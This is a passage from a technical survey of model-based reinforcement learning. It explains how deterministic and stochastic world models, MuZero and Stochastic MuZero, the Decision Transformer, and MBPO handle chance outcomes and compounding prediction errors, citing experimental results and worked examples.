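| PETS, an ensemble of Gaussian networks | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| PETS, mean only | not reported | 99.5 |
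| Variational autoencoder | 66.8 | 95.2 |
| RealNVP, a flow-based model | not reported | 53.6 |

With angles, the mixture of ten Gaussians scored 96.3 when the planner sampled from it, but 70.9 when the planner used its mean. Both planners used the same kind of network, trained the same way, so the lower score comes from discarding the two peaks. A single Gaussian did little better than the mean, because it placed many of its samples between the peaks. A second type of mixture network, which predicts all the state variables together instead of one after another, scored 96.8. The mixture models also learned faster. The one in the table reached a score of 70 in about 1,700 steps, while the deterministic squared-error network took about 5,700.

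The advantage disappeared when angles were represented by their sine and cosine. Deterministic predictions did slightly better than samples from the same type of model in all four comparisons, although Kégl and colleagues do not consider the differences significant. Ensembles came closest to the score the planner achieved with the true dynamics, whether it sampled from them or used only their mean.

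How the deterministic model was trained still made a small difference. The network trained with squared error scored 96.3, significantly below the 98.7 of the mean of the Gaussian network, which was trained by maximum likelihood and could assign a larger spread to some transitions than to others. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2020) concluded that deterministic models were sufficient only if their training allowed this variable spread. The 2021 version more cautiously suggests that the variable spread may act as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely. One possible reason is that the likelihood loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so transitions that are hard to predict have less influence on the mean.

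Because Acrobot has no process noise, the experiment does not show that deterministic models can handle a stochastic environment. The two peaks came from the model's uncertainty and the way the angles were represented. Changing the coordinates raised the squared-error network's score from 70.3 to 96.3 without any model of noise, which matters when diagnosing why a model fails. If the environment could randomly go two ways from the same state, there would still be two outcomes in any sensible coordinates. Kégl and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may apply only to Acrobot.

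### Failures in the search

A planner can also fail with a perfect model if it never tries a good action. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMWM*, a paper on planning from images. Their planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best, and samples new ones around them in the next round. It ran 30 rounds of 300 candidates each, ranking them by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, measured in the compact code that a network computes from each image.

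On two tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and kept the cost and number of candidates the same. Success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% in Two-Room, where an agent must go through a doorway, and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% in OGBench-Cube, where a robot pushes a block to a target. In 86 of the 87 Two-Room failures with the true dynamics, and 127 of the 139 in OGBench-Cube, none of the recorded candidates at either planning step would have reached the goal.

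IMWM adds an "intuition model", a network trained on successful demonstrations to recognize promising actions, and starts the search from the actions in a similar demonstration. With the original learned model, IMWM succeeded in 99.2% of Two-Room episodes and 94.7% of OGBench-Cube episodes. Starting from a demonstration accounted for most of the gain, and on its own raised success to 98.2% and 88.3%. In a third task, however, this lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%.

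These results rule out prediction errors as the main cause of failure on the two tasks with this cost and search budget. They do not fully separate failures of the search from failures of the cost, because CEM uses the cost to decide where to sample next, and a misleading cost could steer it away from good actions before it tries any. Gao and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for other costs or larger budgets.

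*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual failures by comparing the planner's candidates with a sequence known to reach the goal. If the known solution has a lower cost than every candidate, the failure is a search failure, because the planner would have preferred that solution if it had tried it. If at least one candidate has a cost as low or lower, it is a scoring failure.

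On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, search failures accounted for 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. They also accounted for 19 of 25 failures on Wall, a navigation task. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost there from the images that the actions really produced, it ranked a success ahead of a failure 94% of the time. With predicted images, it did so 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

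The size of the prediction errors explains much of this difference. When the errors are small, the planner usually picks a good sequence once it has found one. When they are large, the best-scoring candidate is often one whose predicted result is better than its actual result, and searching longer finds more such candidates. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models, most failures became scoring failures, although the task had not changed. Neither label is conclusive in an individual case, because a longer search may still miss the solution after a search failure, and a planner with a scoring failure may also have missed good actions.

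Neither study was designed to test process noise, but both show that poor performance in a noisy environment does not prove that the model's lack of randomness is to blame. The search may be at fault, or the model may predict even the average motion badly. On PushT, repeating the known solution reached the goal in all 64 development tasks, but in a stochastic environment the same actions might succeed once and fail the next time. Under noise, the same tests would therefore have to compare success rates, and a planner with the true dynamics would have to simulate each candidate action sequence many times. With only one simulation per candidate, it would tend to choose sequences that did well by chance.

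## Planners that mistake luck for the effect of an action

A planner with an accurate model can simulate each action sequence many times to avoid picking one that succeeded by luck. Some agents, however, mistake luck for the effect of an action because they train on rewards or returns without predicting the next observation, which can hide how much of a result was due to chance. This can happen with MuZero, which plans with a learned model, and with the Decision Transformer, which picks the action that usually came before a desired return.

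### How MuZero plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which extends AlphaZero, a program that plans using the known rules of a game, by learning a model instead. *OptionZero* (2025), which builds on MuZero, describes MuZero's three networks. A representation network turns the current observation into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward. A prediction network estimates the value of a latent state and how promising each action is.

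During training, the program runs the model through a recorded sequence of actions and adjusts the networks until the predicted rewards, values and action choices match their targets. The latent state doesn't have to reproduce the screen or the board, so it can omit details that don't affect the result.

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures over many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score,

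score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the action so far, scaled between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the prediction network gives the action, N is the number of visits to the current node, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The constant c is about 1.25. The second term makes the search try actions that have a high P(a) but have rarely been tried. When the search reaches a new node, the prediction network estimates the node's value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, MuZero chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each action.

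In the search tree, edges are actions and nodes are latent states (*TransZero*, 2025). Because the dynamics network is deterministic, each action leads to a single node. If a die roll follows the action, all six results share that node, and the search has to plan one next move for all of them, even though a real player would see the die before moving.

### A wrong model with a lower loss

Jiang shows that training a model to predict rewards can favour a wrong model over the true one, even with unlimited data. He analyses the multi-step reward-prediction loss, a simplified version of MuZero's training loss. To compute it, the program starts from a recorded state and repeats the recorded actions, but draws the following states from the candidate model. It then predicts the rewards in those states and sums their squared differences from the recorded rewards.

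His counterexample is equivalent to a coin game. The agent tosses a fair coin, looks at it, and names a side, earning 1 if that side is facing up and 0 otherwise. It can always earn 1 by naming the side it sees, but the training data come from an agent that names sides at random.

The true model gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each. The wrong model always predicts an imaginary third state in which either answer earns ½. The true model's simulated coin lands independently of the coin in the data, so the two disagree half the time. Each disagreement gives a squared error of 1, so the expected loss is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½, which is always off by ½, so its loss is ¼. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which values the best policy at ½ instead of 1. If the agent could take a guaranteed 0.7 instead of playing, a planner with this model would wrongly take it.

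The same calculation works for any reward. If the recorded reward r has mean m and variance v, and the model independently draws a reward r̂ with mean m̂ and variance v̂, then

E[(r − r̂)²] = (m − m̂)² + v + v̂.

The true model has the correct mean, but its loss includes the variance twice, once from the data and once from its own draws. The loss of a model that always predicts the mean includes only the variance of the data. Jiang notes that the third state never occurs in the data, but the problem remains even if it occurs with some small probability, so incomplete data alone do not explain it.

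The error arises because the program repeats the recorded actions without using the states that followed them. Jiang credits Voelcker and others with making the same point earlier. In a random environment, a good agent responds to what happens, which a fixed list of actions cannot do.

The same method can also make a risky action look too good. Suppose a player draws a card that is good half the time, bets only on good cards, and wins 10 with each bet. Folding earns 0, so a draw is worth 5. But in the records, "draw, then bet" always earned 10, so a deterministic model trained on them would predict 10 for that sequence. The bets won because the player had seen a good card, but the model predicts a win whenever the player bets. Some exploratory bets on bad cards would lower the prediction, but it would still be too high as long as bets followed good cards more often than bad ones.

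Jiang also describes a weakness in the loss that appears even in deterministic environments. In his example, the final action alone determines the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 if every action is "right". An agent acting at random produces that sequence with probability (½)^H, where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, this is about one run in a million, so the loss usually won't rule out the wrong model, and a planner using that model would go right every time. Maximum likelihood on individual transitions avoids the problem because the model can learn each step from any run that includes that step.

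These counterexamples don't show that the loss fails in every task. Jiang points to later work suggesting that it may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

### Correcting the loss

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a broader family of losses that includes MuZero's. These losses measure error in the values of the predicted states, not in the states themselves. In the simplest case, the program draws a next state from the model and compares its value with that of the recorded next state. The expected squared difference again includes the model's variance, so training tends to produce models whose predictions vary too little.

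Their remedy is to subtract this variance. The agent estimates it from the values of two or more outcomes drawn from its own model, because it can't return to the same moment in the real world to draw a second outcome. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is calibrated, meaning that a model which minimizes it also predicts the correct average value, provided the available models include one that does.

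A model can predict the correct average value and still be wrong. In the coin game, subtracting the variance lowers the true model's reward-prediction loss from ½ to ¼, which only equals the wrong model's loss. Comparing values can distinguish the two models, depending on the agent's policy. If the agent looks at the coin, heads and tails are both worth 1 and the imaginary state is worth ½, so the wrong model has a clear error. If it answers at random, all three states are worth ½, so comparing values doesn't distinguish the models.

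Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead in a stochastic environment, if the state space is connected and the transitions and values change continuously. Under these conditions, the value function takes every value between its lowest and highest, so the model can predict a state whose value equals the average over the possible outcomes. In the fork, a model trained with squared error predicts 0 and misses the expected penalty of 1.04. A model trained on values could instead predict 1.02, because 1.02² is about 1.04.

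This prediction is right for only one penalty. If the target moved from 0 to +1, the fork's real expected penalty would be 2.04, but the predicted state of 1.02 would have a penalty of almost 0. The result also covers only a single step and does not let a planner choose different actions after different outcomes.

Many newer agents add a loss that pulls the predicted latent state towards the latent state of the next observation. With squared error, a deterministic model again learns to predict an average. According to Voelcker and colleagues, the average latent state has the correct value only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant, and such a representation can be hard to learn.

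Switching to a stochastic model creates a different problem if the agent also learns values with MuZero's loss. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a win worth 1 or a defeat worth 0. The model may sample a win when the recorded run ended in defeat, and training then pulls the value of winning towards 0. Over many runs, the values of both states move to ½. This happens even if the model is perfect, and subtracting the variance does not guarantee correct values for the individual states. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and learning values separately by temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value using the reward and the state that actually followed it.

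The losses were tested on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems, using models too limited to represent every transition exactly. The corrected loss gave the lowest error in predicted values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. MuZero's loss did poorly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random. The environments did include randomness, but the task was to evaluate a fixed policy, not to plan.

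Voelcker and colleagues also tested seven control tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. Correcting MuZero's loss clearly helped on the humanoid tasks and had less effect on the dog tasks. Although the simulator is deterministic, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks. The team suggests that random predictions make it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model. The results support using stochastic models in some deterministic tasks, but give little evidence of how well these agents would handle process noise.

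### Stochastic MuZero

Stochastic MuZero gives each chance outcome its own branch in the search tree. Schrittwieser (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, describes how it splits every transition into the effect of the action and the effect of chance:

1. The representation network turns the observation into a latent state, as in MuZero.
2. An afterstate network combines the latent state with an action. The result, called an afterstate, represents the situation after the action but before chance intervenes. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice.
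3. A second network estimates the value of the afterstate and the probability of each possible chance code. A chance code is a label for one outcome, such as a particular roll.
4. The dynamics network combines the afterstate with one chance code and returns the next latent state.

The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the environment produces an outcome. At a decision node, the search selects an action using the same kind of score as MuZero. At a chance node, it draws a code according to the predicted probabilities. If it chose the best outcome instead, it would treat the outcome as something the agent controls. It would then value a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise at 10, when the bet is worth 1 on average.

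The chance outcomes are unlabeled, so the program has to learn the codes. During training, an encoder network selects a code based on the next recorded observation. The dynamics network receives this code, and the network in step 3 learns to predict it from the afterstate alone. The encoder learns to choose codes that help the model predict the recorded rewards, values and actions. During planning, the next observation is not yet available, so the search uses the predicted code probabilities.

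This training method removes the mismatch in the coin game. The program now repeats the recorded outcome along with the recorded actions, so a coin that landed on heads in the data also lands on heads in the model. Once the codes separate heads from tails, the model can predict each reward exactly, and the search can name a different side in each branch. The search then values the game at 1. In the card game, betting would earn 10 only in the branch with a good card.

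Selecting a single code is a discrete step, so gradients cannot pass through it to train the encoder. Stochastic MuZero uses the straight-through estimator, an approximation that passes gradients back as if the step were smooth. Voelcker and colleagues point out that this biases the gradients and makes it harder to establish which model training will find.

*Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) lists 32 codes for all the experiments. That is enough for the two random games in the main tests. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls. In 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles, a new tile of value 2 or 4 appears in one of at most 15 empty squares, so there are at most 30 outcomes. Wind acting on a robot can vary continuously, so 32 codes could only divide its effects into groups.

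In the game 2048, Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero and beat earlier programs that knew the game's rules. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), a thesis, combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a variant that needs fewer simulations. This combination averaged 394,645 points after training with three simulations per move. The thesis also tested a program that searches with the game's real rules and evaluates positions using large tables of tile patterns. Its average score rose with longer searches, from 488,028 points with 140 simulations per move to 538,961 with 1,000 and 553,499 with 4,400.

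In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong backgammon program, with a much smaller search. GNUbg looks three moves ahead, with about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 possible rolls between turns, so it examines several million positions. Stochastic MuZero's pseudocode sets 1,600 simulations per move. The model learned to use exactly 21 chance outcomes, the number of distinct rolls, without built-in knowledge of dice.

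Go has no randomness, so it can be used to test whether the extra components for modelling chance hurt performance in a deterministic game. Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as the original MuZero, and it learned to predict only one chance outcome. The agent can therefore learn from data that an environment is deterministic.

Chance codes can also represent another player's decisions. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair et al., 2021) tested an earlier method with discrete codes on a version of chess in which the planner treats the opponent as part of the environment, so the opponent's replies look random. The method significantly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from the same kind of fixed data.

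The original MuZero is still used where chance plays little part. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as strongest in deterministic or effectively deterministic settings and recommends the stochastic version for systems such as wireless networks, where users move unpredictably. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) applies a related agent with afterstates and chance nodes to a puzzle with random pieces.

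### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and does not build a search tree. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return that followed. To use it, the operator enters a desired return, and the network picks the kind of action that preceded such a return in the data. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why this fails when returns depend on chance.

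Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every recorded run with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so an agent asked for 10 will always gamble. It earns 1 on average and would have earned 5 by playing safe. Bayes' rule gives the general form of the mistake:

P(a | s, R) = P(R | s, a) · P(a | s) / P(R | s).

This is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it obtained return R. The operator instead wants to know which action gives the highest average return.

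Asking for 5 would solve the problem here, because only the safe action pays 5. Paster and colleagues use a gambling task in which even a modest request fails. One action always pays 1. Another averages −2.5 but pays 1 half the time. If the data contain the two actions equally often, one third of the runs with a return of 1 come from the gamble. An agent asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

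⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would only make these proportions more precise. The agent's choices also depend on how often the data collector took each action. If the records contained ten times as many gambles as safe actions, the agent would gamble five times out of six.

Assuming unlimited data and a network that learns the recorded proportions exactly, Paster and colleagues prove that an agent asked for a goal can reliably achieve it only if selecting the runs that met the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. In the first example, the gamble wins in 10% of all runs but in 100% of the runs with a return of 10, so an agent that imitates the selected runs behaves as if the gamble always wins. The condition always holds in a deterministic environment, because the same actions always have the same result. This helps explain why the Decision Transformer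 did well on the usual robot simulations and Atari games, which have little or no randomness.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each run with the average return of runs with similar behaviour. A clustering network first sorts the runs into groups. It is trained to preserve information about the agent's actions while making the group labels useless to a second network, which is trained to predict the next state from them. This removes information about luck from the labels. ESPER then trains a policy on the average return of each group. In the first example, winning and losing gambles would fall into the same group, with an average of 1, and the safe runs would form a group with an average of 5. The highest return that could be requested would then be 5, which would lead to the safe action.

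The team compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns the values of actions from recorded data and deliberately keeps its estimates low. They tested the methods on the gambling task, Connect Four against an opponent that fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of 2048 in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum.

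| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's result in Connect Four is uncertain because the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.2 instead of 0.8. ESPER did best in either case, but the comparison with CQL depends on which figure is correct. Each result comes from three training runs.

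In the game 2048, increasing the training data from 5% of the five million steps to all of them did not improve the Decision Transformer, but it moved ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. CQL, which estimates each action's average return over lucky and unlucky runs alike, solved the gambling task perfectly. The failure therefore comes from selecting runs by their return, not from learning from a fixed dataset.

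In another test on the gambling task, Paster and colleagues trained several versions of ESPER with different settings. The versions whose group labels still helped to predict the next state performed worse, as the theory implies. ESPER needs a reasonably good dynamics model to detect whether the labels carry this information, and training can be sensitive to the settings because its networks are trained against each other. The team tested ESPER only with returns as goals, and they note that an average may be less appropriate for a goal such as reaching a scene shown in a picture.

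## How errors accumulate and planners exploit them

Even a planner that averages correctly over random outcomes can fail, because noise carries the system into states that the training data do not contain. The model may predict badly there, and each bad prediction becomes the input for the next prediction. A planner that compares many action sequences also tends to pick those whose results the model overestimates.

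### Drift away from the training data

Suppose the state s is a machine's distance from its target position, and it changes according to

s' = 1.1s + u,

where u is the control action. Any deviation grows by 10% per step unless the controller corrects it. If an engineer starts a noise-free simulator at s = 0 and applies no control, the state stays at 0, and a thousand steps of data contain the same transition a thousand times. A network that predicts 0.5s, 1.1s or 2s fits these data perfectly. The data also contain only one action, so they give no information about the effect of u.

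Now let process noise with standard deviation 0.05 disturb the state at every step. Each step multiplies the existing variance by 1.1² = 1.21 and adds 0.05², so the variance after n steps is

0.05² · (1 + 1.21 + 1.21² + … + 1.21ⁿ⁻¹).

After 20 steps without control, the standard deviation is about 0.73, more than 14 times that of the noise in a single step. A controller that sets u = −0.2s changes the factor from 1.1 to 0.9, and the standard deviation then settles near 0.11. Good control therefore limits the range over which the model has to be accurate. But noise moves even the controlled system away from s = 0 at the first step, and the noise-free data contain only s = 0.

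Noise in the training data can help here. A single noisy run of 20 steps without control visits enough different states to estimate the factor 1.1 to within roughly 0.1, but it gives no information about the effect of u.

Data recorded under feedback have a less obvious gap. If the controller always sets u = −0.2s, the recorded transitions fit the wrong model s' = 0.9s as well as they fit the true one. In the wrong model, deviations fade by themselves and control has no effect. A planner that uses this model and penalizes control effort would set u = 0, and the real deviations would start to grow. Starting from 0, the state after 20 steps would have a 64% chance of lying outside the range that held 99.7% of the training data.

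Varied actions, such as the random ones that Nagabandi and colleagues used, distinguish the two models. Collecting new data and retraining also helps, but each time the policy improves, it can reach new states. Janner, Fu and colleagues measured this effect in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). They trained a model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data.

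### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far prediction errors can distort the value of a policy. Let J*(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real system, and J(π) its expected return in the model. Assume that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max. Then

|J*(π) − J(π)| ≤ γ/(1−γ) · V_max · E[TV(P, P*)].

P and P* are the predicted and true distributions over the next state. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. V_max = R_max/(1−γ) is the highest possible return.

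The proof compares runs that follow the real dynamics for the first t steps and the model afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition. The return changes by the difference between the average value of the real next states and that of the predicted ones, with values calculated in the model. Since every value lies between 0 and V_max, this difference is at most V_max times the total variation distance. Discounting these differences and summing them over all steps gives the factor γ/(1−γ).

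With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an average distance of 0.001, the error in the return can be as large as 9.9, when the highest possible return is 100. The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) enters the bound twice, once in the sum over steps and once in V_max. Janner and colleagues describe a similar bound as quadratic in the horizon because they count both factors, while Jiang calls the growth linear because V_max only sets the scale of the return. Jiang points out that almost all methods that learn from single transitions, including many without a model, have errors that grow at least linearly with the horizon.

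As in the earlier bound for smooth values, the average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the real system, not over the recorded data. If no state-action pair occurs more than C times as often under the policy as in the data, the average error in use is at most C times the average error in training. For the machine whose data contain only s = 0, no finite C exists once noise moves the state away from 0.

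### Why a small squared error gives little protection

Practitioners find that compounding errors are especially bad in learned models, even though in theory errors grow no faster in model-based methods than in most others. Jiang argues that this happens because the usual training method does not make the one-step error in the lemma small.

The theory assumes that the model outputs a distribution and is trained by maximum likelihood. With enough data, and if the available models include the true one, this training makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence small. The KL divergence measures how much worse the model's probabilities predict the outcomes than the true probabilities would. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most √(KL/2).

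In deep reinforcement learning, researchers more often train a model to predict a single next state by minimizing squared error. Suppose the next state is always 0.500 and the model predicts 0.501. The squared error is one millionth, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the model and the environment put all their probability on different values. By this measure, a picture with one wrong pixel is as far from the correct picture as a picture of something else.

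When process noise is continuous, the total variation distance between a deterministic model's prediction and the true distribution is always 1, even if the model predicts the mean exactly. This is because any single value has probability zero under the true distribution. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 and the model instead outputs a Gaussian with the same spread, an error of 0.01 in the mean gives a distance of only about 0.08.

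The model may still be useful when the distance is 1, because the smoothness condition discussed earlier can limit the error in the return.

How fast a small error grows also depends on the system. Suppose a model of the uncontrolled machine has learned a factor of 1.12 instead of 1.1. Starting from s = 0.1, its first prediction is off by only 0.002, but after 20 steps it predicts 0.96 when the true value is 0.67. If the machine is under feedback and the model has learned 0.92 instead of 0.9, the error never reaches 0.01, because old errors shrink along with the deviations.

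*Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) shows errors growing in a learned model of a simulated one-legged hopper. Over 1,000 replays of the same 450-step action sequence, the model's simulated runs spread further and further apart, and their average gradually lost the regular hopping motion. Averaging may cause some of this loss, since runs that hop out of step have a nearly flat average even if each one still hops. But the widening spread means that the model could no longer predict where the hopper would be.

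### Training a model on its own predictions

One way to limit compounding errors is to train the model to recover from them. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) illustrates this with Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit adds 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye adds another 10. The bullseyes move back and forth, but the model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show their direction.

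Although the agent can earn points without hitting a bullseye, this weakness made the model with the lowest possible one-step error almost useless for planning. Its mistakes about the bullseyes produced an image unlike any in the game. It had no training on such images, so it made further mistakes, and within a few steps whole targets disappeared. Another model of the same type made the same errors on real images, so one-step error on real states could not distinguish the two, but it made reasonable predictions from flawed images and its targets survived.

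Hallucinated Replay, an earlier method of Talvitie's, trains models for this ability. It runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions. At each step, the model receives its own previous prediction as input and is trained to predict the environment's real next state. Talvitie proves that the error measured this way gives a tighter limit on the error in a policy's value than one-step error does. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and a blind policy, which chooses actions without looking at the state, such as a fixed sequence or uniformly random actions.

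The method fails in random environments for the same reason as the reward-prediction loss that Jiang analysed. Even a perfect model samples its own outcomes, which can differ from the real ones. Talvitie's example is a fair coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. If the model's coin shows tails and the real one shows heads, the model correctly predicts that its coin will stay tails, but the method counts this as an error. A model trained on these pairs would learn that a coin lying on the table has an even chance of turning over at every step. Talvitie notes that the problem affects any method that compares sampled runs of a model with runs of the environment.

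Random actions can cause the same mismatch in a deterministic environment. If the policy samples its actions based on the state, the two runs may receive different actions and diverge for that reason alone. Choosing the actions from the environment's state and copying them to the model prevents this, but the model may then get no training on the actions that the policy would choose in the model's own states.

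Talvitie defends the restriction to deterministic environments by arguing that apparent randomness is often unmodelled detail, such as debris under a robot's wheels. This fits Shooter, where the direction of the bullseyes is hidden. But a learner that cannot observe the debris will still see the wheel slip in one run and grip in the next, and its model can sample the wrong outcome.

Errors in predicted states can also make predicted rewards wrong. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, uses a version of Shooter in which an explosion marks each hit and its shape shows how many points the hit earned. A model that predicts each pixel from only a small neighbourhood around it gets some explosions wrong. The resulting images never occur in the real game, so even a reward function that is exact for every real state may give them any value. In the paper's experiments,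 such reward functions could ruin planning.

The remedy is again to run the model and the environment side by side, this time training the reward function to give the model's flawed state the reward that the environment gave at the same step. This greatly improved control when the dynamics model was flawed. But the guarantee again requires a deterministic environment and a blind policy. With random outcomes, the learned rewards would move towards the average of the possible rewards, as values do under MuZero's loss.

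### Short rollouts from real states

Another reply to compounding is to stop each simulation before the errors have grown. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the method that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the transitions.
2. Train several networks on the stored data. Each one outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward.
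3. Pick stored states at random and simulate k steps from each with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network at every step.
4. Train the policy on the simulated transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that normally learns from real transitions. SAC also trains a value network, which estimates the return from each state and action.
5. Repeat the procedure with the improved policy.

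These simulations are called branched rollouts because each one branches off from a real state. The drift in step 3 can last at most k steps. However, the starting states come from older policies, so they may differ from the states the current policy would reach.

Janner and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's error under the current policy. After combining two of its terms, the bound states that the real return is at least the return estimated from branched rollouts minus

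2R_max · [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m/(1−γ)].

The first term comes from the outdated starting states and falls as k grows, while the second comes from the model and rises. Adding a step to the rollout lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and raises the second by ε_m/(1−γ), so it is worthwhile only while γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m.

The first version of the analysis used only the model's error on the old data and assumed the worst about how this error would grow under a new policy. This amounts to replacing ε_m with ε_m + 2ε_π, which always exceeds ε_π, so the best rollout length was zero and the model would not be used at all. Measurements of how well models generalize to new policies justified using a smaller error. With ε_π = 0.1, ε_m = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, for example, the best length is 69 steps.

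The bound is more useful as an explanation of the trade-off than as a guarantee. In this example, with rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, yet the bound allows the real return to be 1,690 lower than the estimate. For a deterministic model under continuous noise, ε_m is 1, so the formula never justifies using the model for even one step.

On standard MuJoCo tasks, MBPO learned much faster than methods without a model. On the Ant task, it did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC after three million. To check that the model was responsible, the researchers also ran SAC on the hopper task with no simulated data but as many training updates per real step as MBPO. The extra updates sped up learning only slightly.

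On the hopper task, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Although the model was still accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, policies trained on them did worse than policies trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the simulations were too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

An agent trained with one-step rollouts can still account for later rewards, because the value network estimates the return after the simulation ends. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that without such an estimate, a policy that maximizes only the reward collected inside the rollouts becomes short-sighted, and at the shortest rollout length it ignores the future entirely.

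### Later tests of MBPO

Compounding may not be the main problem, because training on a model's predictions can fail even with one-step rollouts. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested a faster implementation of MBPO that used only one-step rollouts. This version consistently beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection on which MBPO had become known for good results. On six of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC did, even though both collections use the MuJoCo physics engine. A second method that trains on simulated data failed in the same way.

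One-step prediction errors were larger on the tasks where MBPO failed. They settled well below 25% of the size of the true values on the Gym tasks, above 25% on most of the failed tasks, and above 100% on the failed hopper tasks. But several standard remedies, aimed at the model or the value network, did not close the performance gap, and the paper concluded that the gap was fundamental.

The same two researchers later found a fix. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) counts seven failed tasks and traces most of the failures to two details of model training. First, one network predicts both the next state and the reward, and their scales can differ so much that the network barely learns the reward. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards stayed close to zero while the real ones were clearly positive. Model-generated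 transitions made up 95% of each training batch, so the value network learned to assign little value to any action.

The second detail is that MBPO's networks predict the change s' − s, as the controller of Nagabandi and colleagues did. On the humanoid task, predicting the change instead of s' itself made the networks' predicted variance much larger, which made the simulated transitions unreliable.

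Rescaling the targets and predicting s' directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks while keeping its strong results on Gym. Neither change was enough alone. The other two tasks both use a hopper, and their state includes a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. A single Gaussian represents such jumps poorly. With the sensor removed, MBPO with both changes matched SAC on one of these tasks but still failed on the other.

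Methods that allow for the model's errors still needed the repair. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) introduced a variant of MBPO that adapts its rollouts to where the model seems reliable. On the humanoid task, this variant and a similar one failed with the original model training and recovered with the repaired training.

The tests show that limiting compounding errors is not enough if the one-step predictions are bad. All the tasks are deterministic, however, so the tests do not measure how MBPO performs under process noise. The diagnosis also relies partly on measurements from single training runs, although the final comparison used six runs per task.

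### Why optimizers find a model's errors

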